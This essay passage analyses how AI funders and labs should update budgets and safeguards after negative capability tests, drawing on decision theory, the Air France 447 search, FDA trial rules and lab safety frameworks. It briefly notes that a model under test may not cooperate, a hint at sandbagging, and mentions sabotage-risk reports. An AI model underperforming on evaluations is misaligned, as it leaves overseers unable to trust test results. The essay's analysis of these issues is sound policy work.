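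They also asked 2,072 American adults to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. Participants responded fairly well to how much good the money would do, but too little to how likely each catastrophe was, and they spread the money too evenly. Telling them the factor by which full funding would multiply the chance of surviving each risk didn't help. If professional funders do the same, they will react too weakly to a finding that changes only the probability of a threat. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time.

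Multiplying the survival chances matters much less when every risk is small. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga compared a risk with a 90% chance of survival to one with a 99% chance. A small increase in the first chance is worth only 10% more than an equal increase in the second. For risks below about 10%, funders can add up the risk reductions instead.

### Work that lasts and work that serves several risks

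Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns the total effort a field has received, not the effort it receives each year, and this can change the answer a good deal. Suppose the three risks have received 300, 300 and 400 units of work over the past decade, and funders have 100 more to spend this year. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, biology should have 22% of the new total of 1,100, or 244 units, but it already has 300. If the old results are still useful, biology should get no new money until the total reaches 1,350, which would take three and a half years at this rate.

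The yearly share of 22% is right for work that people must keep repeating, such as testing each new model or monitoring how customers use it. The results of most AI safety research last longer than a test score, but not forever. A funder who trusts a negative finding could therefore cut long-lasting research on that threat more than monitoring for it.

Some work helps with several risks at once. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, makes both biological misuse and hacking harder. Suppose a shared programme is a quarter as effective against each of the three risks as specialised work. Its weight is then a quarter of the three risks' combined weight of 1, or 0.25, and its share of the budget is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%. After the negative finding, its weight falls to 0.225 and the total, including the shared programme, falls to 1.125, so its share is still 20%. The share for specialised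 biology work falls from 24% to 18%. Shared work is therefore a sensible investment for a funder who expects beliefs about particular threats to keep changing.

### What another test is worth

A funder or lab can often buy more evidence before changing a budget. Suppose that after a negative finding there is a 4% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A safeguard programme would cost 5 units and work perfectly, and an unprotected failure would cost 100. Without further testing, dropping the programme is slightly cheaper, because the expected cost of failure is 4 units (4% of 100). The break-even probability is 5%. The same comparison of costs determines how strong a clean result must be before release.

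Now suppose the lab can first run another test, with 80% sensitivity and no false alarms, and will build the safeguard only if the result is positive. There are three possibilities:

- The model is capable and the test detects it (3.2%). The lab pays 5 for the safeguard, which adds 0.16 to the expected cost.
- The model is capable and the test misses it (0.8%). The failure costs 100, which adds 0.80.
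- The model is not capable (96%). The lab pays nothing.

The test lowers the lab's expected loss from 4 to 0.96, so it is worth up to 3.04. This amount, the test's value of information, is more than three-quarters of the original expected loss.

The value depends heavily on where the probability stood before the test:

| Chance that the model is capable | Cheaper choice without a test | Its expected cost | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
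|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Drop | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 4% | Drop | 4 | 0.96 | 3.04 |
| 5% | Either | 5 | 1.20 | 3.80 |
| 10% | Build | 5 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| 20% | Build | 5 | 4.80 | 0.20 |
| 30% | Build | 5 | 5.00 | 0 |

Information has value only if it could change a decision. If the lab starts at 30%, a negative result would leave the probability at about 8%, and the lab would build the safeguard anyway. The test is worth most at 5%, where the lab is indifferent between building the safeguard and not building it. A first negative finding can therefore make a second test more valuable. For a lab that starts at 20%, this test is worth almost nothing, but once other evidence has lowered the probability to 4%, it is worth up to 3.04.

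If the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, needless safeguards add 0.24 to the expected loss, but the test is still worth 2.80. Low sensitivity reduces its value more. At a starting probability of 4% and with no false alarms, the test's value is 3.8 times its sensitivity, so a test with 20% sensitivity is worth only 0.76.

Sensitivity here is the chance that the second test catches a capability the first one missed. If a lab repeats the first test with the same weak prompts, that chance may be 20% or lower, even though the test catches 80% of capable models in general. The second test is worth the full 3.04 only if it uses different elicitation, different users or a different task.

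### When the warning comes too late

So far we have assumed that the lab could wait for a positive result and still build the safeguard in time. Suppose instead that the safeguard takes a year to build and the harm would come six months after the test. A positive result would reveal a failure the lab could no longer prevent. The expected cost is 4 with or without the test, so the test is worth nothing.

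Real cases are less clear-cut. Let q be the probability that a lab which starts building after a warning will finish in time. The value of the test is then:

3.2% × (100 × q − 5)

If q is 100%, this gives 3.04, as before. The result falls to 1.44 if q is 50%. If q is 5%, it falls to zero, and the safeguard is no longer worth building after a warning.

A lab can estimate q by adding up the delays. Suppose tests would reveal a capability a year before anyone could use it to do serious harm. The lab tests every three months, takes a month to analyse the results and needs six months to build the safeguard. In the worst case, the capability appears just after a test, and the safeguard is ready ten months later. If the safeguard takes nine months to build, the worst case is 13 months, which is a month too long. Testing every month would reduce it to 11 months.

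The year of notice is the doubtful part, because OpenAI's models went within one generation from failing every attempt at the AI Security Institute's hardest network test to passing it in every completed run.

When lead time is long, a lab can prepare part of the safeguard in advance. Suppose it spends 1 unit now on a small team that designs the safeguard and keeps it ready to be finished quickly, for another 4, if a test comes back positive. The expected cost is then 1 for the team, 0.13 for finishing the safeguard and 0.80 for a missed capability, or 1.93 in all. That is less than half the cost of either dropping the programme or building it in full. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value".

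The team is worth paying for much more because it saves time than because it saves money. If the lab could still restart an abandoned programme in time, but for 15 units instead of 5, the higher price would add only 0.32 to the expected cost, since the lab would need to restart only 3.2% of the time. Spending 1 unit to avoid that would be a waste. So before a funder pays to keep a team together on the grounds that rebuilding it would be expensive, it should ask whether rebuilding would also take too long.

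*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason to do some work before a warning. It models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers while AI advances rapidly. In this model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage, so earlier knowledge protects more of the remaining period. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The scenarios are assumed, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when rapid progress does, which favours early work. If the danger continued indefinitely, early knowledge would still have an advantage, but there would be more time to catch up.

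### Where to look after a failed search

A negative finding also affects where researchers should test next. Search theory, which grew out of naval work in the Second World War, addresses this problem. In its basic form, an object lies in one of several areas. Searchers assign a probability to each area, estimate how likely a given effort is to find the object if it is there, and divide their effort to maximise the overall chance of finding it. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) describes Koopman's solution for the case where the chance of detection follows an exponential curve, and extends it to other curves.

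In the exponential case, suppose an area has probability p of containing the object and has already received z units of search. The probability that the object is there and searchers have missed it so far is p × e^(−z), and the value of a little more search there is proportional to this probability. Searchers should start where this value is highest and add the next-best area when the two values are equal. With probabilities of 50% and 30%, they should search the first area alone for about half a unit (ln(5/3) = 0.51) and then divide their time equally between the two.

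After a failed search, Bayes' rule multiplies each area's probability by the chance that the search would have missed the object if it was there, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose three areas have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a search of the first finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding the object if it was there, the new probabilities are 9%, 55% and 36%. If it had only a 50% chance, they are 33%, 40% and 27%.

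Unlike a lost object, which must be somewhere, a dangerous capability may not exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could help only novices cause harm, a 10% chance that it could help only trained people, and an 80% chance that it could help neither. A trial on novices, which would detect a danger through them 80% of the time, finds nothing. The chance of danger through novices then falls to about 2%, while the chance through trained people rises slightly to about 11%. The total falls from 20% to 13%, which is reassuring, but trained people now account for five-sixths of it instead of half, so the next test should probably involve them.

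### The silent beacons of Air France 447

The search for Air France flight 447 shows what happens when searchers trust a failed search too much. The airliner disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Its last automatic position report and the messages that followed put the wreck within 40 nautical miles of a known point, an area of more than 17,000 square kilometres. The water there is about 4,000 metres deep in places.

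The plane carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have sent an acoustic signal for 30 to 40 days. Ships towed microphones along the expected flight path for a month and heard nothing. In August 2009, a sonar search of an area the microphones had not covered also failed.

Oceanographers then traced the floating bodies and debris back to a probable crash site. They recommended searching a rectangle north and west of the last known position, which they gave a 95% chance of containing the wreck. In April and May 2010 ships searched the rectangle and its surroundings with sonar, and again found nothing. They also lost almost a week to a false alarm because the French Navy thought it had found beacon signals in old submarine recordings. The site they went to check for those signals was 40 nautical miles from the wreck, according to *Sea Search Operations* (2012), the official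 review by BEA, the French air accident investigators.

In July 2010 the BEA asked Metron, an American consulting firm, to combine all the evidence into a probability map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. Metron gave 35% weight to a uniform spread over the whole circle, 35% to the pattern of nine earlier accidents, in which every plane had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble started, and 30% to the drift calculations. It then reduced the probability of each place according to how well people had searched it.

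The search team had to estimate how likely its microphones were to hear the beacons. The equipment had at least a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres. According to *In Search of AF 447* (Stone, 2011), data from past crashes suggested that both beacons were very unlikely to fail, but the team doubted this and gave each an 80% chance of surviving the crash. It also thought that the two would probably survive or fail together. These estimates lowered the chance of detection to 77%, so hearing nothing in an area multiplied the probability that the wreckage was there by 0.23.

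On these figures, there was about a 16% chance that both beacons were dead and a 7% chance that the microphones had missed a working one. So if the wreck was in the searched area, there was about a 70% chance that the silence was due to dead beacons. This troubled the team enough that they drew a second map, which assumed neither beacon had worked and so ignored the silence. It gave a high probability to an area near the centre of the circle that the microphones had covered.

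The final search began at the centre in late March 2011. It skipped places that sonar had already covered but included those where people had only listened for beacons. After about a week, an underwater vehicle found the wreck 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. The microphones had passed over the area on June 22 and 23, 2009. BEA calculates that they came within about 2,000 metres of one beacon, close enough in theory for an operator to hear it.

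The 2010 search had cost €12 million, and the successful one cost about €4 million. Stone and colleagues think a Bayesian analysis before the 2010 search would have led to the wreck up to a year earlier. The beacons' silence had misled the searchers by making the right area look already checked, although the drift rectangle was also wrong. When the BEA graded the quality of the first search, it assumed that the beacons were working.

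Investigators later tested the one beacon they recovered and got no normal signal, even with a new battery. Stone and colleagues conclude that the crash had damaged it. BEA calls the test inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the accident and could not show whether the beacon was able to transmit just after the crash. Whether or not the crash disabled it, nobody heard a beacon that should have been within range.

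A simplified calculation shows why each later failure to find the wreck elsewhere should have made searchers doubt the first search more. Suppose the area the microphones covered started with a 60% chance of containing the wreck. After the microphones detect nothing, this falls to 26%. If a sonar search with a 90% chance of success then covers everywhere else and finds nothing, the area's probability rises to about 78%, and the chance that both beacons were dead rises from its original 16% to 58%. Searchers who had set the area's probability to zero could not have revised it this way, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

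Stone and colleagues say they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together, as in this example, instead of drawing two separate maps. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), they point out that if the beacons had worked, the first search would very probably have heard them and nobody would have called in the team. Because of this selection effect, a search still going after a year is far more likely than an average one to involve broken beacons, so the record of past crashes understated the chance that these had failed.

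The searchers had checked on site that the microphones worked, but nobody could check the beacons. An AI evaluator can be in the same position, because even with a good positive control, the evaluator must still assume that the model under test is cooperating. If other evidence keeps pointing to a capability that the test didn't find, the evaluator should question that assumption.

### Why to move slowly, and why to move at all

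In the example with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, switching from the old shares to the new ones moves almost 8% of the effort but does only as much good as a 1.5% increase in the total budget. Moving half as much effort achieves about three-quarters of the gain, because the first units to move come from the least valuable work in biology and go to the most valuable work elsewhere.

The work lost when people change fields can easily exceed a gain of this size. Suppose 100 people work in the three fields, and each person who changes field loses half a year's output while learning the new one. Moving eight people loses about 4 person-years of work and gains about 1.5 a year, so the move takes more than two and a half years to make up for the loss. By then, a newer model may well have made the finding out of date.

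If the evidence instead cuts biology's weight tenfold, from 0.3 to 0.03, its share of effort should fall to 4%. Moving 26 people loses 13 person-years of work, but the new division does as much good as a 25% larger budget would, so the gain makes up for the loss in about six months. The gain from moving people grows much faster than the change of belief, so small updates justify gradual changes, while large ones can justify moving people at once.

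Gradual changes can cause very little disruption. If 30 people work in biology and 10% leave each year without being replaced, about 22 remain after three years, and nobody has had to retrain. Funders can do the same by letting grants end on schedule and putting new money elsewhere. Moving gradually also limits the harm if the finding is wrong, since a funder who learns of the mistake after a year has lost three people instead of eight.

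Losing a trained team is harder to reverse than keeping one too long. A funder who keeps a team for an unnecessary year wastes a year's salaries but can still close it afterwards. If the funder closes it instead, its members may move to other jobs and take their unwritten knowledge of failed approaches with them. This is a good reason to keep a few experienced people who could expand the work again, particularly where lead times are long. It only weakly supports keeping everyone, because rebuilding depends more on those few people than on the size of the team.

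When people stay where they are, we lose the work they could have done on other risks. Without that loss, all these reasons for caution would also justify never moving. Suppose that of every 100 people, 60 work on biology, 30 on hacking and 10 on loss of control. Before the negative finding, with the original weights, the next person would have done eight times as much good on loss of control as on biology. After it, they would do 12 times as much. Most of the case for moving therefore existed before the study came out, because loss of control was already neglected.

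The people or money for a neglected risk don't have to come from biology, either. A lab can also take them from capability research or from serving its customers. Gan compares these two sources by how much service customers would lose for each unit of risk removed. On one leading lab's 2026 accounts, they would lose less if the resources came from capability research. After a negative finding about one threat, a lab may move effort only within the safety budget, because that is the budget under discussion, and so overlook less valuable work elsewhere in the company.

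If 10 people worked on biology and 60 on loss of control, instead of the reverse, the next person would still do three times as much good in biology as in loss of control after the negative finding.

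## What should be fixed before the result is known?

After a null result, sceptics tend to say that the test was too weak, while optimists say the matter is closed. The same data can often support both claims. For example, the Active Site trial began without a stated threshold for how large an effect would matter, so readers could choose one after seeing the numbers.

Scientists usually guard against this with preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan of the main outcome and the analysis before collecting data. It seems to make a large difference. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers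 registered their main outcome first. Other things may have changed too, but the most likely explanation is that researchers could no longer pick whichever outcome looked best.

Preregistration of this kind mainly prevents false positives. Because Active Site had registered its main outcome, nobody could later present the cell-growing task as the main result. But after a null result, people mostly argue about whether the test was good enough and what should happen next, so researchers have to settle those points in advance too.

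### What to write down

The plan should state the threat model and who it leaves out. If a trial will test only novices, critics who worry mainly about trained biologists can say in advance that no result will change their views much. The funder then knows before paying that the trial will settle less than hoped.

The plan also needs to state the smallest effect that would matter, and why. A funder might choose a doubling of the success rate because that would double the expected number of successful attackers. Giving the reason lets critics dispute it before anyone knows which threshold would favor their position.

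The plan should next specify the required sensitivity to an effect of that size, and a positive control that must pass. Sensitivity can fall well short of the plan if the tasks prove too hard, as they did in the Active Site trial. The organisers can allow for this by deciding in advance what to do if the control group does worse than expected, such as recruiting more people or calling a null result inconclusive.

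An expiry date stops people from citing the result forever. It could be six months after the last data are collected or when a clearly more capable model is released, whichever comes first. Last, the plan should specify what each possible result will change and who will decide which one occurred.

### Three outcomes and what each would change

Suppose a funder plans to repeat the Active Site trial with current models, and cares about whether model access doubles the success rate. It can sort every possible result by the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates. If the whole interval is below 2, the trial has excluded a doubling. If the interval lies entirely above 1 and reaches 2 or more, the trial has found an effect. If it contains both 1 and 2, the trial is inconclusive. An interval from 1.1 to 1.8 therefore counts as "excluded", because the models help, but by less than the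 funder cares about. If the positive control fails, the result is inconclusive wherever the interval falls.

If a trial has an 80% chance of excluding a doubling of the success rate when the models give no help, it also has roughly an 80% chance of finding an effect when the models double the success rate. In each case, it has about a 17.5% chance of being inconclusive and a 2.5% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. The likelihood ratio for a doubling versus no help is therefore 2.5 ÷ 80, or 1/32, if the trial excludes a doubling, 32 if it finds an effect, and 1 if it is inconclusive.

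To turn these ratios into budgets, take the earlier weights of 0.3 for biological misuse, 0.3 for hacking and 0.4 for loss of control. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that current models double novices' success. Of the 0.3 for biology, 0.2 comes from that possibility and would rise or fall with its probability. The other 0.1 comes from people the trial does not test. (These numbers are invented too.)

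| Result | Chance of a doubling afterwards | Biology's share of effort | What the funder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect excluded | 3% | Falls from 30% to 14% | Lets grants on novices end on schedule, keeps monitoring, retests by the expiry date |
| Inconclusive | 50% | Stays at 30% | Moves nobody and considers a better test |
| Effect found | 97% | Rises from 30% to 41% | Puts new money into safeguards without waiting for a second trial |

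Filling in such a table helps show whether the trial is useful, since a funder who would write 30% in every row does not need the trial to set its budget. The middle row needs a limit on how many repeats the funder will pay for. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the likely answer can keep asking for a larger study.

Meeting this standard takes more participants when few people succeed. If about 6% succeed without a model, as in the Active Site trial, each group would need about 510 people. With an easier task that 20% complete without a model, each group would need only about 130. By this standard, the Active Site trial was inconclusive, because its interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

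Reducing a result to one of three labels also discards information. The Active Site data, for example, were strong evidence against the forecasters' prediction even though they could not exclude a doubling. The funder can still use the full data to update its beliefs. The labels only prevent it from choosing, after seeing the result, which feature of the data should change its funding.

### The diabetes-drug rule

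The FDA, the American drug regulator, used a rule like this for more than a decade. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a popular diabetes drug, and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% interval 3% to 98%). The FDA had approved the drug because it lowered blood sugar in trials that were too small and short to show much about heart risks.

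In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance for new diabetes drugs. Companies had to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events in people taking the drug with the rate in a control group. What happened next depended on the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio:

- At 1.8 or above, the company had to run a larger safety trial before approval.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to bring the limit below 1.3 with a trial after approval.
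- Below 1.3, the company would generally need no further trial of heart risk.

The best estimate also had to be reassuring. In the FDA's example, an estimate of 1.5 would be worrying even if the upper limit was under 1.8. The FDA also asked companies to include older and sicker patients, in whom any harm would be easier to see.

This reversed the incentive to run small trials. Under an ordinary significance test, a company that studied too few people would probably find "no significant increase" in heart attacks. Under the 2008 rule, a trial with 30 events split equally between the groups would have an upper limit of about 2.05, and the drug would fail. A company needed about 122 events to have a 90% chance of getting below 1.8 with a harmless drug, and about 611 to have the same chance of getting below 1.3. If 2% of participants have an event each year, that means about 6,100 and 30,500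 patient-years.

The two limits meant patients did not have to wait for the larger trial. The FDA accepted more uncertainty at first but required it to be reduced later. The same compromise would suit AI models that developers can still restrict or withdraw.

The trials were expensive, but they provided more than reassurance. Four of them, of saxagliptin, alogliptin, sitagliptin and empagliflozin, enrolled more than 43,000 people in total, and none showed an overall increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. But patients given saxagliptin had 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure, which was not part of the main comparison, and empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%. Smaller trials would probably have missed both effects.

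The original alarm may have been exaggerated. In 2013, after independent reviewers re-examined a large trial of rosiglitazone, the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. In 2018 its advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement for new drugs. In March 2020 the agency withdrew the guidance, noting that none of the completed trials had found an increase in the events the rule was designed to detect. It proposed that companies instead collect at least 4,000 patient-years of data on a new drug, including data from patients with heart and kidney disease. If the control group were the same size and 1% of people had an event each year, there would be about 80 events, enough to rule out roughly a doubling of risk.

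So the FDA changed a fixed threshold, but it did so publicly, after 11 years, using evidence from trials that companies had to run because of the threshold.

### What the current AI frameworks require

AI companies set their own limits. Anthropic's current policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, and Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The published version was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). All three companies have also signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

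| | What must a developer show? | Safety margin | When does it test again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A strong argument that the risk is low, with no tests fixed in advance | No set size | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analysis for much more capable models |
| Google | That the model has reached none of the listed capability levels | "Alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels | When a new version is materially more capable |
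| OpenAI | Scores below preset warning levels, or an internal safety group's judgement | No set size | When a model is substantially more capable or its use changes |
| EU Code | That the risk is acceptable under criteria the developer has already written down | Required, to allow for weak elicitation and later progress | At least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions |

None of these texts gives a confidence level, a smallest effect that matters or a minimum sensitivity. The EU Code comes closest to a preregistered plan because it requires developers to define their risk levels in advance and justify their margins to a regulator, but it lets developers choose the numbers.

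Google draws the firmest conclusion from a negative finding. If its assessment shows that a model has reached none of the listed levels, the model "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". That conclusion depends on how sensitive the assessment is. Google sets no minimum sensitivity, though it says it tries to test with suitable tools and computing power.

Google's alert thresholds have a sensible purpose, which is to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A simple version of the calculation is:

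alert level = critical level − (progress per month × months between assessments) − measurement error

A company that tests less often needs to set its alert further below the critical score. If the critical score is 60, scores rise by 2 points a month and the test can be wrong by 4 points, the alert should be set at 50 when assessments are three months apart and at 44 when they are six months apart.

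Google reassesses a model when the model changes, so better elicitation or new tools for an unchanged model would not automatically lead to a new assessment. Google relies on monitoring after release to catch those improvements. Anthropic reports on a calendar schedule, but a report can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, so the evidence may be seven months old just before the next report is due. With the illustrative half-life of 12 months, only 67% of correct negative findings would still hold by then.

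Anthropic's "strong argument" can take account of evidence that a fixed test would miss, but reasonable people may disagree about how strong an argument is. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the next report, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. A numerical limit would not end every such disagreement, but it would show whether the reviewers disagreed about the evidence or about how much was enough.

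### When Anthropic could not rule the capability out

Since October 2024, Anthropic's rules had required stricter safeguards for each new model unless it could make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the company's capability thresholds. So when its tests gave no clear answer in 2025, the burden of proof was already on the claim that the capability was absent.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" protections. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but could no longer do so.

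One of the tests measured how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to Claude Opus 4's system card, small groups with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would add minimal risk and one of 5 or more would add significant risk, so the result, taken literally, was a negative finding.

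Anthropic decided that the uplift was too close to 2.8 to be reassuring, and the statistics support that decision. The margin of error on each score was 13 points. If the internet group's true average had been 20%, the uplift would have been over 3. The FDA's rule would have led to the same answer because it uses the upper limit rather than the best estimate. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model with an uplift of 1.7 in the same trial, under its ordinary safeguards.

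The stricter protections included classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related requests, and better security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic could add them at short notice because it had started early. In October 2024 it published its plans for both and said it was already building the classifiers. If it had waited for a test to show that it needed the safeguards, it would have had to delay the model by months or release it without them.

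Anthropic had no rule for relaxing these safeguards. Its 2026 policy promises to keep or improve them and names no result that would end them, so even a very large trial showing no uplift for novices would not automatically change them. That is reasonable if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they are meant to prevent, and it avoids removing them on evidence that will soon be out of date. But if no negative finding can lead to less protection, the safeguards will continue to burden legitimate biologists whether or not the danger is real.

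OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2026. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the unreleased Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking, which means being able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards without waiting to be sure. The new monitoring required about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had treated the lack of proof in August as a negative finding, it would have spent those two weeks with weaker safeguards around a model it later rated as critical.

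### Who has to prove what?

Both companies chose caution when they could not be sure. Whether governments should require the same is a matter of dispute.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, a group of mainly American academics, argues that scientific understanding of AI's risks should guide policy. It says policymakers should ask about marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to fund research, require more openness from developers and watch for early signs of harm. They also want policymakers to decide in advance how they would respond to particular discoveries, an approach close to the outcome table above.

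The best argument for this position is that precautions without evidence can have no limit. Nobody can show that a model would never do something rare and terrible, since testers would need hundreds of thousands of trials without harm to show that the harm rate is below even one in 100,000. If failing to rule out a danger is enough to justify restrictions, then every danger anyone can imagine justifies them. Governments would then spend money and political goodwill on the most vivid threats instead of the most likely ones. Large companies could also afford the required tests more easily than small ones.

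Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence is biased. Companies control access to their models and choose what to publish. Researchers find some harms easier to measure than others, and harms that have never happened leave no data. Tobacco companies held off regulation for decades by calling for more research. If governments insist on strong evidence before they act, they will systematically neglect risks that are hard to study and risks that powerful companies don't want studied. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first regulations to produce evidence, and suggest 15 aims, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

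The best argument for requiring safeguards until a developer has ruled out a danger is that it gives the developer a reason to pay for a good test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a good test would reveal a dangerous capability, and that the necessary safeguards would cost 5 units. If the law allows release without safeguards unless somebody has found a danger, testing can only hurt the developer, at an expected cost of 0.5 units (10% of 5). If the law requires the safeguards until the developer has ruled the danger out, testing saves it 4.5 units on average. The FDA used this kind of rule to get its large heart trials, which few companies would have run voluntarily.

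Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can change faster than researchers can study it, so policymakers who act on weak evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those who wait for strong evidence may have no protection in place when harm occurs.

Both camps want developers to disclose more and governments to fund better tests, so they agree on more than the titles suggest. They differ on what to do in the meantime. No single default makes sense for every risk, because without evidence decision-makers have to rely on their prior beliefs and on how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier safeguard example, someone who initially puts the chance of danger at 20% should build the safeguard when evidence is missing, and someone who puts it at 1% should not.

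The incentive argument implies that a developer should carry the burden of proof in the common situation where it alone has the access needed to run a good test and mild safeguards are available. The case is weaker when the only safeguard is to withhold a useful model, or when nobody can design a test that would settle the matter. In either case, a regulator should say what evidence would be enough, even if it is less than proof. The FDA did this with its threshold of 1.8, which did not require companies to show that a drug added no risk.

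### Can developers game the thresholds?

A developer can get a negative finding by testing badly, with simple prompts, few tools or easily confused participants. A rule that uses the upper limit of an uncertainty interval removes the advantage of testing too few people, but it doesn't correct for weak elicitation, which makes a model look less capable than it is even when the estimate is very precise. The plan therefore has to include a positive control and a minimum effort at elicitation.

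A developer could also get around the rule by repeating the trial. Suppose the true effect is exactly at the limit, so that each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly excluding it. A developer that runs 20 trials and publishes only the most reassuring result has a 40% chance of getting at least one that wrongly excludes the effect. A public register that recorded every trial when it started would reveal the other 19.

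Honest companies also fall short of their own plans. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it had also not designed the tests to establish the safety margin its policy required. It judged the effect on safety to be minimal. Readers could hold the company to account for these lapses only because it had written down specific requirements beforehand. That is a reason to fix requirements in advance even when some will be missed.

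### Do thresholds go out of date?

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold during training, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The company would be due to test it again before then.

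In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold margin and extended the interval from three months to six. It explained that frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their methods, and that nobody could yet predict how large the margin should be. Both reasons are believable, but a longer interval calls for a larger margin under the formula for an alert level.

The other two companies made similar changes. In its 2023 draft, OpenAI called for tests after every doubling of effective compute. In its 2024 framework, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. None of these figures appears in the later texts in the table above. The companies had tied their tests to the size of training runs, which became a poor guide once models began to improve in other ways.

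Some thresholds also become harder to check as models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its models anyway, to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

A test is likely to go out of date before the reason for running it does. A plan can therefore keep the same smallest effect that matters and the same consequences for each result, while letting evaluators replace tasks once models saturate them. An expiry date makes this easier, because everyone knows when the next version is due and nobody has to change the rules mid-decision.

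### Who may rewrite the rules?

This is the most serious objection, because companies have often changed their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 company policies with a procedure for updates, but only 9 that covered how often to test and 7 that covered elicitation.

Until it revised its framework in April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The revised version allows the release of a highly capable model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The old ratings also took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it sounds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, considered the new structure more sensible but criticized OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that the safeguards work. The revision also removed persuasion from the list of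 tracked risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after Astra had come close to the critical level.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating its stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. The standard had already excluded attacks by the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The revision excluded attacks by any sophisticated insider and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which they were more likely to do with clever prompts than by stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the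 company did not yet have to meet the standard.

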